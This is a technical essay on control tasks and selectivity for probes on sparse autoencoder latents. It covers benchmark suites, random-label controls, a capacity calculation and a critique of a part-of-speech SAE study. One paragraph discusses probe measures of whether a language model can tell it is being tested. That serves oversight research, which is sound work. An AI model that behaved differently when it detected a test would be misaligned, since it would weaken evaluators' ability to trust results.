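# Control tasks and selectivity for probes on sparse autoencoder latents

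## Sparse autoencoders, sparse probing and what a probe score leaves open

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any one moment. Researchers train SAEs in the hope that each number will track one recognisable thing, such as French text, a legal phrase or a hostile tone. Nobody has a list of the things a language model really represents, so an SAE can't be checked against one. A common substitute is sparse probing, in which a simple classifier receives a handful of the SAE's numbers and has to predict a labelled concept from them. The resulting score depends on the SAE, but also on the freedom to choose which numbers the classifier receives and on what the language model or the text itself had already supplied. Control experiments try to separate these contributions.

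### Activations and the autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. SAE work mostly uses the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream vector has 2,304 entries, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) note in the web post that launched *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs.

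A single entry of the residual stream seldom means anything on its own. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a likely cause called superposition, in which a model that has to represent more features than it has dimensions must pack them into overlapping directions. The paper adds that nothing about the residual stream encourages features to align with its individual entries. An SAE is meant to separate the overlapping features by mapping each activation vector into a much wider space.

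For an activation vector x with d entries, the encoder computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc is an n × d matrix, W_dec is a d × n matrix, and the two b terms are learned offsets. The function f sets many entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and its value on a token is that latent's activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction, and the columns form the dictionary. The number of latents, n, is the dictionary's width.

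Training uses no labels. In the basic design, f is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule named TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values and zeroes the rest. This directly sets L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Their largest SAE, trained on activations from GPT-4, has 16 million latents. In the full benchmark paper, *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of more ordinary sizes, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and described an L0 between 20 and 200 as the usual range. An SAE with 65,000 latents has about 28 for every entry in Gemma-2-2B's activation vector, and an L0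 of 100 means that about 0.15% of the latents are active on a typical token.

Good reconstruction from few active latents does not show that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every input perfectly by assigning each its own latent, but would explain nothing. This is why researchers are interested in tests that use human concepts.

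### Sparse probing on one concept

A probe is a small supervised classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal activations. Gurnee and colleagues developed sparse probing, which limits the classifier to k units, to find individual neurons that respond to a concept. Gao and colleagues adapted the idea to SAE latents, and SAEBench made it a standard test. The SAEBench version works as follows for the concept "is this text in French".

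1. The experimenter gathers texts in French and in other languages, runs each through the language model and records the activations at one layer.
2. The SAE's encoder converts every token's activation vector into latents. A text has many tokens but only one label, so the experimenter averages each latent over the tokens of the text. Every text is now a row of n averages.
3. For each latent, the experimenter takes its mean over the French training texts, subtracts its mean over the other training texts, and ignores the sign. The latents are then in order of how far apart the two means lie.
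4. The k latents at the top of the ranking stay, and the rest drop out.
5. A logistic regression learns one weight for each remaining latent and one offset. It adds up the weighted latents and converts the sum into a probability that the text is French.
6. The experimenter scores the finished probe on held-out texts, which played no part in the ranking or the fitting.

When k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one latent. The experimenter still uses the labels twice, first to pick the latent and then to set the threshold by regression.

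Protocols differ in how they pick latents. For each of 61 classification tasks, Gao and colleagues fit a separate one-variable probe to every latent and report the best result, which in a dictionary of 16 million latents is the best of 16 million probes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by mutual information, a measure of how much a latent's firing reveals about the label, and keeps the top 1, 20 or 100. Karvonen and colleagues chose the difference in means because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it performs about as well as more elaborate methods.

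The averaging in step 2 can hide what a unit responds to, as Gurnee and colleagues illustrate with French. When activations are averaged over a whole text, a unit that responds to French nouns looks much like one that responds to French verbs, or to French in general. Nearly every French text contains nouns, so a latent for French nouns could score almost perfectly on the document-level question. It would predict French text well, but it would be wrong to describe it as a latent for French in general.

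### Accuracy, AUC and chance

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. Its chance level, the score a probe can get without any information about the text, depends on the mix of classes. If half the test texts are French, guessing gets about 50%. If only a fifth are French, a probe that always answers "not French" gets 80%.

Chance accuracy on a SAEBench task depends on its share of positives, which Karvonen and colleagues keep at 0.2 or above. *AbsTopK* (2025), which reuses the same 35-task protocol, describes the subsets as balanced, and the published numbers fit that description better. Karvonen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B for a baseline that probes k raw entries of the residual stream. If most tasks had one positive for every four negatives, always answering "negative" would score 0.8 on those tasks and easily beat that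 baseline. So 0.5 is the safer chance level to assume for SAEBench, which puts a score of 0.72 only 22 points above chance.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the class mix. It is the probability that the probe rates a randomly drawn French text as more likely to be French than a randomly drawn text in another language. Chance is 0.5 whatever the class proportions, and 1.0 means that the probe ranks every French text above every text in another language. AUC also does not depend on the probe's threshold, so a probe that ranks texts well can have a high AUC even if a badly placed threshold lowers its accuracy.

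### The two common test suites

Most published scores come from SAEBench's sparse probing test or from a larger collection now usually called SAE-Probes, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The two set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | SAEBench sparse probing | SAE-Probes, as first published |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets | 113 yes-or-no datasets |
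| Examples per task | 4,000 for training, 1,000 for testing | Up to 1,024 for training, 1,945 for testing on average |
| Input to the probe | Latents averaged over a text of up to 128 tokens | Latents on the last token of a text of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Latents kept (k) | 1, 2 and 5, with most attention to 1 | Mainly 16 and 128 |
| Score | Accuracy | AUC |

SAEBench's five datasets cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament documents (Europarl), the programming language of GitHub files, and the topic of news articles. Each task is to distinguish one class from the others. Most of the tasks involve identifying a document's topic or language, which a few telltale words can often reveal. Karvonen and colleagues cut the first 150 characters of every GitHub file as a rough way to remove one such giveaway, licence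 notices.

SAE-Probes covers a wider range of subjects and difficulty. At the easy end, 21 of its tasks are about two-word phrases, such as "living room" or "blood pressure". Others are about whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence logically follows from another, which sport an athlete plays, or which cancer a medical text discusses. Seven tasks come from SAEBench, so the two suites are not fully independent. SAE-Probes also uses the last token, so the model must have carried the relevant information forward to the end of the text, whereas an average over tokens can pick it up wherever it occurs.

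The maintainers of SAEBench have since added a version of the 113-task set to the benchmark, and recent work such as *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports scores on both task sets. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives typical values for a widely used SAE, the 65,000-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Its accuracy with a single latent is 0.722 on SAEBench's tasks and 0.763 on SAE-Probes, while with five latents it is 0.852 and 0.800. Even for a fixed SAE, the score changes by 4 to 5 points with the choice of tasks and by up to 13 points with the number of latents.

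### The usual inference and its rivals

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues justify the test by arguing that if a few latents align well with a concept, a probe on those latents will be accurate, even though the SAE wasn't trained to find that concept. People who use the benchmark reason in the opposite direction, concluding from an accurate probe at small k that the SAE has isolated the concept. The original claim doesn't justify that conclusion, because something other than alignment might also make a probe accurate.

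The main reason to take a high score as evidence that the model represents the concept is that k, the number of latents the probe uses, is small. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe lacks the capacity to memorise patterns that are only correlated with the concept, so its success is a more reliable sign that the model represents the concept explicitly. A probe on one latent can't combine thousands of weak clues from the full activation vector, as a dense probe can. This is a good argument against one kind of error, but it does not rule out three other explanations for a high score, and more than one can be true of the same SAE.

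Judging a sparse probe's capacity by the number of weights in the finished probe leaves out the search for its input latents, which may also affect its score. There are about 10²² ways to pick five latents from 65,000, although ranking latents by class means examines them one at a time and so explores far fewer combinations. Scoring on held-out texts removes the effect of chance matches. If 65,000 latents were independent coin flips, the best would match the labels on about 53% of 4,000 balanced training texts but only 50% of new ones. Held-out scoring does not remove correlations that are incidental but stable. Among tens of thousands of directions, even arbitrary ones, some will be more active on French than on other languages, and this will also be true on new texts. To test for the effect of the search, researchers use a control task, which keeps the inputs but assigns labels at random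 by a fixed rule. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

The information may also have been easy to read from the activations before the SAE encoded them. If French text already lies to one side of a simple boundary in the residual stream, many ways of re-expressing the activations will preserve that separation, and the SAE's training explains little of it. SAEBench's comparison with k raw entries of the residual stream, the baseline that scored 0.65, cannot rule this out, because a concept can be readable along a direction that spans hundreds of entries even when no single entry reveals much. The relevant controls are dense probes, which measure how much of the information was readable in the original activations, and random or frozen dictionaries, which measure how much of it reaches a few latents without a trained SAE.

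Finally, a probe may be able to predict the label from the words in the input, even if the model has learned nothing about the concept. French documents contain French words, and a language model with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so an average over a text carries some information about which words occurred in it. Probes can also rely on features of the text that are unrelated to the concept. On a task that separates ChatGPT's writing from human writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires mainly on punctuation but has an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. To measure how well probes can do from the text and the architecture alone, researchers train an SAE on an untrained language model and run the same probes on its latents.

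## How a control task measures probe capacity, and how it changes for sparse latents

Control tasks with random labels come from research on ELMo, a language model released in 2018 that produces a vector for each word in a sentence based on the word and its context. Probes on these vectors could predict a word's part of speech with about 97% accuracy, which looked like evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) questioned this inference in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, so the accuracy may come from the probe's own learning. They proposed the control task to quantify that possibility.

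### One random label per word type

The method relies on the difference between a word type, which is a distinct word such as "dog", and a word token, which is one occurrence of it. In the part-of-speech task, every token has one of 45 tags. To build the control task, the experimenter randomly assigns one of these tags to each word type in the vocabulary, roughly matching the tag frequencies in the real data. Every token of that type then gets the same tag, in any sentence. If "dog" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test data is labeled as a past-tense verb. The experimenter then trains the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels. Selectivity is the accuracy of the probe on the real tags minus the accuracy of the probe on the control task.

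The control tags are random, so a probe can't predict a word's tag from properties such as being a noun or a plural. But the same words appear in training and test sentences, so a probe can still do well on new sentences if it recognises each word and has memorised its tag. The highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, plus the share the probe gets right by guessing on the rest. Control accuracy therefore measures how well a probe can memorise a long list of arbitrary word-tag pairs from a given set of vectors.

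Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, which a probe has to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real tags fell only to 97.2%, and selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not help.

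Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network built on ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe reached 96.3%, so judging by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added almost nothing to the second layer. But the probe's selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang inferred that probes on the second layer depend less on recognising individual words. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the control task shows that a probe could have memorised words from the untrained network's vectors, not that it did so when it learned the real tags.

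### Objections to the control task

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. A lookup table with no trained parameters can therefore do the task as well as any probe. It returns the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for words that weren't in the training data. Choosing probes for high selectivity thus means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, because people also learn a language partly by memorising its words.

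Their larger objection concerns what probing is for. They define the goal as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a label T,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, one should always use the most accurate probe available, however well it memorises. The question of whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task becomes a false choice, because a probe can only learn the task from information that the representation contains.

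This argument is correct if the aim is to find out whether the information is there. Sparse probing has a different aim, since nobody would use a single latent to estimate the total information in a language model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that others may care about how easily a probe can extract the information, and say that the field had hardly tried to define this ease. Accuracy at a fixed number of latents, k, is a crude measure of it. Because the limit on the probe is part of that measurement, it makes sense to ask how accurate a probe under the same limit could be on arbitrary labels.

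A result from *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) is harder to set aside. They compared three ways to read parts of speech out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two were ordinary probes, a logistic regression and an MLP. The third put the question to GPT-2 itself, after a sequence of vectors trained to steer the model towards the right tag. They tested all three on the real tags and on a control task that gave each word one random tag, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

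| Accuracy (%) | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

By selectivity on the trained model, prompting is the worst of the three. On the untrained model, where a probe has only the text and its own learning to work with, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the other two do much better. If a good probe is one that learns little by itself, the control task ranks them in the wrong order. However, prompting works through GPT-2's own layers and may fail on random weights for reasons unrelated to capacity, and Li and colleagues say they can't fully explain the pattern. Whichever ranking is right,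 control accuracy fell from the trained to the untrained model even though the probes were the same and the labels were equally arbitrary. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recover a word's identity from the representation.

Selectivity can even be negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked linear probes for 12 properties through the training of two small open models from the Pythia family. In both models, selectivity was below zero at all 19 points they examined for two of the properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on grammatically, and the word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. Both properties depend heavily on context, while the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily read from the residual stream, so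 the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones. Selectivity for both still rose steadily during training, so the probes were picking up real information about these properties.

Hewitt and Liang's results include similar cases. Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on, which can be anywhere in the sentence. The control task assigned each word type one of only three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. An MLP probe using the untrained network's vectors scored 86.5% on the real task and 9 points more on the control.

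A control task can also make selectivity too high. Five of the properties that Wang and colleagues studied were statistics of short word sequences, and they split the data so that no sequence occurred in both training and test sets. Memorising training sequences therefore could not help on the test set, and the control score, here the share of variance explained, was negative in every case. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the score on the real task. Whether selectivity is too low or too high, the size of the distortion depends on how hard the control task is, so zero selectivity is not a natural dividing line between good and bad probes. Selectivity is better suited to comparing probes or features on the same pair of tasks than to judging a single score.

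### Capacity when the probe chooses its inputs

Hewitt and Liang varied capacity by changing the number of hidden units in the probe and the rank of its weight matrices. By that measure, a sparse probe with k = 1 has almost no capacity, but fitting it also involves selecting a latent. Specifying one latent from a dictionary of 16,384 (2¹⁴), a common size, takes 14 bits. There are about 2⁶³ ways to pick five, so specifying five takes about 63 bits. These are upper limits on how much information the selection can hold about the training labels. A thousand random yes-or-no labels contain about 1,000 bits, so a sparse probe can't memorise them as an MLP might, but it can still fit them better than chance.

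How much better is possible to estimate for an idealised dictionary. The following calculation is the author's own, from textbook formulas, and not a published result. Suppose that the 16,384 latents are independent of one another and continuous, so that no two texts have exactly the same value, and that a random half of the training texts are positive. The training AUC of any single latent then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of

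(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is 0.0183. With 50 of each, it is 0.0580. At these sample sizes the AUC is close to normally distributed.

A probe can give its latent a negative weight, so an AUC of 0.42 is as useful as one of 0.58. The best latent is therefore the one that lies furthest from 0.5 in either direction. Among 16,384 independent normal variables, the largest deviation is on average about 4.13 standard deviations, which gives

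0.5 + 4.13 × 0.0183 ≈ 0.58 with 1,000 training texts

0.5 + 4.13 × 0.0580 ≈ 0.74 with 100 training texts

| Training texts | Standard deviation of one latent's AUC | Best training AUC | Expected AUC of that latent on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0580 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0183 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.0091 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The last column stays at 0.50 whatever the size of the dictionary, because chance matches don't carry over to new texts. The number of latents affects the training score much less than the number of labelled examples does. With 16 million latents, as in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, the best training AUC on 1,000 texts would be about 0.60 instead of 0.58.

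Real latents violate both assumptions. Many are correlated because they respond to similar text, and a thousand near-copies of one latent amount to a single attempt at matching the labels. This reduces the effective number of candidates below 16,384 and lowers the best training score.

Most latents are also zero on most inputs, which limits how far their AUC can get from 0.5. With an L0 of 100, an average latent in this dictionary is active on about 0.6% of tokens. If the probe uses only the last token of each text, such a latent is active on about 6 texts in 1,000. Even if all six were positive, its AUC would be only 0.506, because all the other texts would be tied at zero. The latents that get the highest AUC by chance will therefore mostly come from the minority that are active often. Averaging over the tokens of a text weakens this effect, since a latent that is active on any token gets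 a non-zero average.

SAEBench also ranks latents by the difference in class means without dividing it by each latent's spread. With random labels, this favours latents with large and variable activations, whether or not they separate the two groups well. The figures of 0.58 and 0.74 are therefore closer to an upper bound than to a prediction for a real SAE.

### Which random labels can reach held-out data

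The calculation gives every text its own random label, whereas Hewitt and Liang tied the label to the word type so that it would recur. They contrasted this with earlier experiments that gave each training example an unrelated label. Later descriptions often omit the distinction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and does not mention word types. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each question in a visual benchmark one random answer from A to D and attributed any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity.

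That interpretation doesn't fit the design. The study scored its probes by five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the questions and testing on the rest. If each question occurs only once, no probe can predict the random answer to an unseen question better than chance, so expected control accuracy is 25% and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Powerful and weak probes would differ greatly in control accuracy on the training questions, but not on the held-out ones.

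Shuffling labels example by example is still a useful check for mistakes. If the same text is in both the training and the test set, a probe can memorise its random label in training and reproduce it at test, and the control score will rise above chance. The control score also rises if the experimenter picks the latent by its score on the test data. With 100 test texts and the idealised dictionary, this would give a control AUC of 0.74 instead of 0.50. A score at chance is evidence against such errors, but it doesn't measure memorisation that would carry over to new texts.

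Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found this problem in a published measure of whether a language model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers take the difference between the model's average activations on test-like and ordinary prompts, and check how well this direction separates other prompts. They compute an AUC at every layer and report the largest distance from 0.5. Choosing the layer this way raises the score even for a meaningless direction. Noël built such directions by randomly swapping which prompt of each pair counted as test-like, and their scores were between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the largest model in the comparison, the published value was 0.190, while the random directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203 depending on how the prompts were formatted. There were only a few dozen layers to choose from, far fewer than the latents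 in an SAE.

To measure memorisation that does carry over to the test data, the labels must depend on something that recurs there, such as word type or position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, needed a control for position. They took the activations at each step of a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. Some insertions led to the right answer, and a linear probe learned to predict which ones would. Insertions from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in the text.

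They built two control tasks to check this. In the first, all activations at a given position share one random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising positions and memorising their labels. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but which question succeeds there is random. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the real probe had an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, against 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. The first control could score well above chance because the test questions were new but the positions were not. The second control is more informative for their claim because its low score shows that the real link between position and success accounts for little of the probe's score.

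The second design would suit SAE probes well. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent that seemed to detect ChatGPT's writing. An experimenter could shuffle the labels separately among texts that end in a full stop and among texts that don't. The texts labelled as ChatGPT's would still end in full stops more often, but every other difference between the two labels would disappear. The latent would score about as well as before, which would show that it had been relying on punctuation. If the labels were shuffled across all texts instead, its AUC would fall to 0.50, and its score on the real labels would look like evidence that it detects ChatGPT's writing.

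The number of recurring units determines how much a sparse probe can memorise. Suppose that the texts come from ten equally common sources, such as websites, that five sources chosen at random are labelled positive, and that each latent has a typical value for each source. There are 252 ways to choose five sources out of ten, so a latent that ranks the sources in random order has a 2 in 252 chance of placing all the positive ones at the top or all at the bottom. Among 16,384 independent latents, about 130 would separate the two groups perfectly, including on new texts from the same sources. With 100 sources, the earlier calculation applies with sources in place of texts, and the best AUC is about 0.74 on both training and test data. With 10,000 sources, it is about 0.52.

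Hewitt and Liang's original control is therefore a lenient test for a sparse probe, because a threshold on one latent can't store a random label for each of the many thousands of word types in a vocabulary. The probe can gain a little from very common words that have their own latents, but it should look highly selective almost regardless of SAE quality. The control also doesn't carry over directly to document-level tasks such as "is this text in French", because a document has no single word type to determine its label. Assigning a random label to each of a few dozen authors, websites or code repositories would be a harder test, and closer to the shortcuts a probe could use in such data.

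### Rerunning the choice of latents

Most of a sparse probe's freedom is in the choice of latents, so the control has to include that choice. For every new set of random labels, the experimenter should rank all the latents again, keep the new top k and fit a new probe. Keeping the latents selected on the real labels and refitting only the final classifier would make the control score too low and the selectivity too high. In the example with ten sources, a latent chosen earlier for French would separate the random groups less than 1% of the time, whereas a new search would nearly always find one that separates them.

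*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) measured how a similar shortcut affects false positives in health research, where studies often try several models on data from a few dozen people and report the best. Alve simulated 40 participants whose data had no relation to their labels, then compared the best of eight models with results on shuffled labels. The test should have given false positives in 5% of simulations. It gave them in 24% when the winning model was kept fixed for every reshuffling, and in 4% when the search was repeated each time. Each figure comes from at most 30 simulations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the two procedures gave identical results when there was only one candidate model, as they should.

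Alve's general rule is that a control should repeat every step that uses the labels. In SAE work, some of these steps are easy to miss. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looks for latents that track the first letter of a token. It trains a logistic regression on the full activations, then picks the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to the regression's weights. The second step doesn't use the labels directly, but the regression's weights depend on them, so a control would have to retrain the regression too. Choosing a latent directly by sparse probing with k = 1 gave almost the same results in that study. The rule also covers the choice of layer, k and the strength of any penalty, if the experimenter tuned them on the labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas departed from the rule slightly by giving their control probes the penalty they had chosen for the real probes, which may have lowered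 the control scores a little.

A single set of random labels is not enough, because one draw may happen to suit some latent unusually well. Repeating the procedure B times gives a range of control scores, and the p-value that Alve uses is

p = (1 + number of control scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

With 99 repetitions, the smallest possible value is 0.01. The value shows whether the real score exceeds the scores that the same search gets on arbitrary labels of that kind. Selectivity, computed with the average control score, shows by how much.

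### An SAE cannot add information

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, limits what a better probe score can mean. If Z is computed from X alone, then for any label T,

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

An SAE's latents are a fixed function of the activations, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. Imperfect reconstruction suggests that they usually contain somewhat less, and keeping only k of them can only reduce the amount further. Training the SAE, even on billions of tokens, doesn't change this, because the trained SAE applies the same function to every text and so can't add information about a particular text's label that wasn't already in that text's activations.

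The same reasoning applies one step earlier, because a language model's vectors are themselves computed from the text. Pimentel and colleagues argue that two different sentences will practically never produce identical vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This also holds for a model with random weights, provided that its vectors stay distinct. We therefore can't use the presence of information to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, or a good dictionary from a poor one that happens to be reversible.

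Measured scores can nevertheless rise after processing. In principle, the vectors of BERT, a language model, contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. But when Pimentel and colleagues estimated the amounts with trained probes, the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The theorem still held for the true quantities, but the probes had limited training data, and the useful information in BERT's vectors was harder to learn to extract from that data.

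A probe on SAE latents can beat a probe on the original activations for two possible reasons, even though the latents contain no extra information. The SAE may have made a pattern easier to extract, by turning something the probe could not express, or could express only with many weights, into the value of a single latent. The probe may also have a better inductive bias, meaning that its built-in preferences among possible rules suit the task. A logistic regression on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has to estimate 2,304 weights, whereas a one-latent probe only has to choose the right latent. If one latent closely matches the concept, a few dozen labelled texts may be enough to find it. With thousands of labelled texts, the logistic regression can catch up with the one-latent probe and overtake it, because its input contains at least as much information.

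Averaging over tokens complicates the comparison. The inequality applies to the full set of token activations in a text, but a dense probe often receives only their average. An SAE applies a nonlinear function to each token before averaging, which can preserve a brief signal that cancels out when the raw activations are averaged first. For example, a single mention of a disease in a long text could activate one latent strongly but barely change the mean activation vector. A probe on averaged latents could then use information that is missing from the averaged activations, even though the SAE has added none. The dense probe's disadvantage would come from averaging the raw activations, so a dense probe that receives each token's activations separately would not have it.

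## Experiments that give SAE latents random labels

Only two studies appear to have trained probes to predict random labels from SAE latents, and only one of them reports the control scores. A few other studies use shuffled labels or related statistics to decide which single latents to trust.

### Part-of-speech probes on Llama 3

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied Hewitt and Liang's word-type control to an SAE in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They used Llama 3 8B and a public EleutherAI SAE with 131,072 latents, and read the residual stream at layer 30, close to the model's output. Their text came from GUM, a collection of English from many genres in which every word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. The training portion has about 177,000 words. When the model split a word into several tokens, they used the latents on the first token to represent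 the word.

These are not sparse probes with a fixed k. For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate words with that tag from all others, using every latent that fired at least once in the collection. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, but 10,043 latents still had a non-zero weight for nouns and 460 for symbols. To get a shorter list, they ranked the latents with positive weights and computed

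Cov(k) = share of the tag's words on which at least one of the top k latents is active

They then kept the smallest k for which Cov(k) reached 0.95. This took 16 latents for prepositions and similar words, and 60 for proper nouns. Together, the lists for all 17 tags contain 498 different latents. A single classifier that used only these latents to choose among the 17 tags had a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87.

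For the control, they gave each word type a random tag and ran the probe again. It scored 0.54 on accuracy and 0.42 on macro F1. A tag's F1 combines the share of its words that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses for that tag that are right. Macro F1 averages this over all tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones such as nouns. With the real tags, the paper's text reports 0.88 on accuracy and 0.97 on macro F1. It describes the gap as 34 to 37 points, but the two macro F1 scores it gives are 55 points apart.

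| | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.54 | 34 |
| Macro F1, real score from the text | 0.97 | 0.42 | 55 |
| Macro F1, real score from the results table | 0.78 | 0.42 | 36 |

The figure of 0.97 is almost certainly a mistake. It appears in none of the paper's tables, and even punctuation, the easiest tag for the 498-latent classifier, has an F1 of only 0.96. The tabulated 0.78 gives a gap of 36 points, and rounding could explain the 37.

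Bondielli and colleagues say that their SAE probe needs about an eighth as many features as a probe on the 4,096 raw activations, which suggests that the score of 0.88 comes from the 498 selected latents. They don't specify whether the control probe had to use the same 498, which were chosen using the real tags, or could use a new selection from the full dictionary. If it had to use the same 498, the selectivity is too high.

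### How much the word alone explains

Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the gap that "lexical identity plays a minor role". The control supports a narrower conclusion, that the probe can't reach 0.88 by memorising an arbitrary tag for each word. With real tags, a probe that has learned the tags of "dog" and "cat" will probably also get "horse" right, because nouns tend to have similar vectors. Random tags make that kind of generalisation impossible. A probe that uses only the word's identity and ignores context could therefore still be highly selective.

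The paper's comparison with dense probes suggests that this may be close to what happens.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

An embedding is a token's vector before the model takes any context into account. A probe on embeddings matches the SAE probe on both measures, so the word alone is enough to explain the SAE probe's score, although the two probes may get different words right. Depth also made little difference when Bondielli and colleagues repeated the selection at layers 2 and 15. The short lists gave accuracies of 0.87 and 0.88 at those layers, compared with 0.87 at layer 30. They also found that the latents for verbs and nouns overlap on words such as "drink", which can be either. Scoring the probes only on such words would test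 more directly whether the latents reflect grammatical role in context.

Bondielli and colleagues report no control task for either dense probe, so we can't tell whether the SAE latents are more selective than the original activations. The layer-30 dense probe would be less selective than the SAE probe only if its control accuracy were above 0.58. For the embeddings, the threshold is 0.54. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 0.71 on random tags with ELMo's first layer, so a dense control accuracy above either threshold wouldn't be surprising, although they used a different model and set of tags.

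### Replacing the selected latents

In a second control, Bondielli and colleagues kept the real tags, replaced some of the 498 selected latents with random ones, and retrained the classifier.

| Selected latents kept | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.16 |

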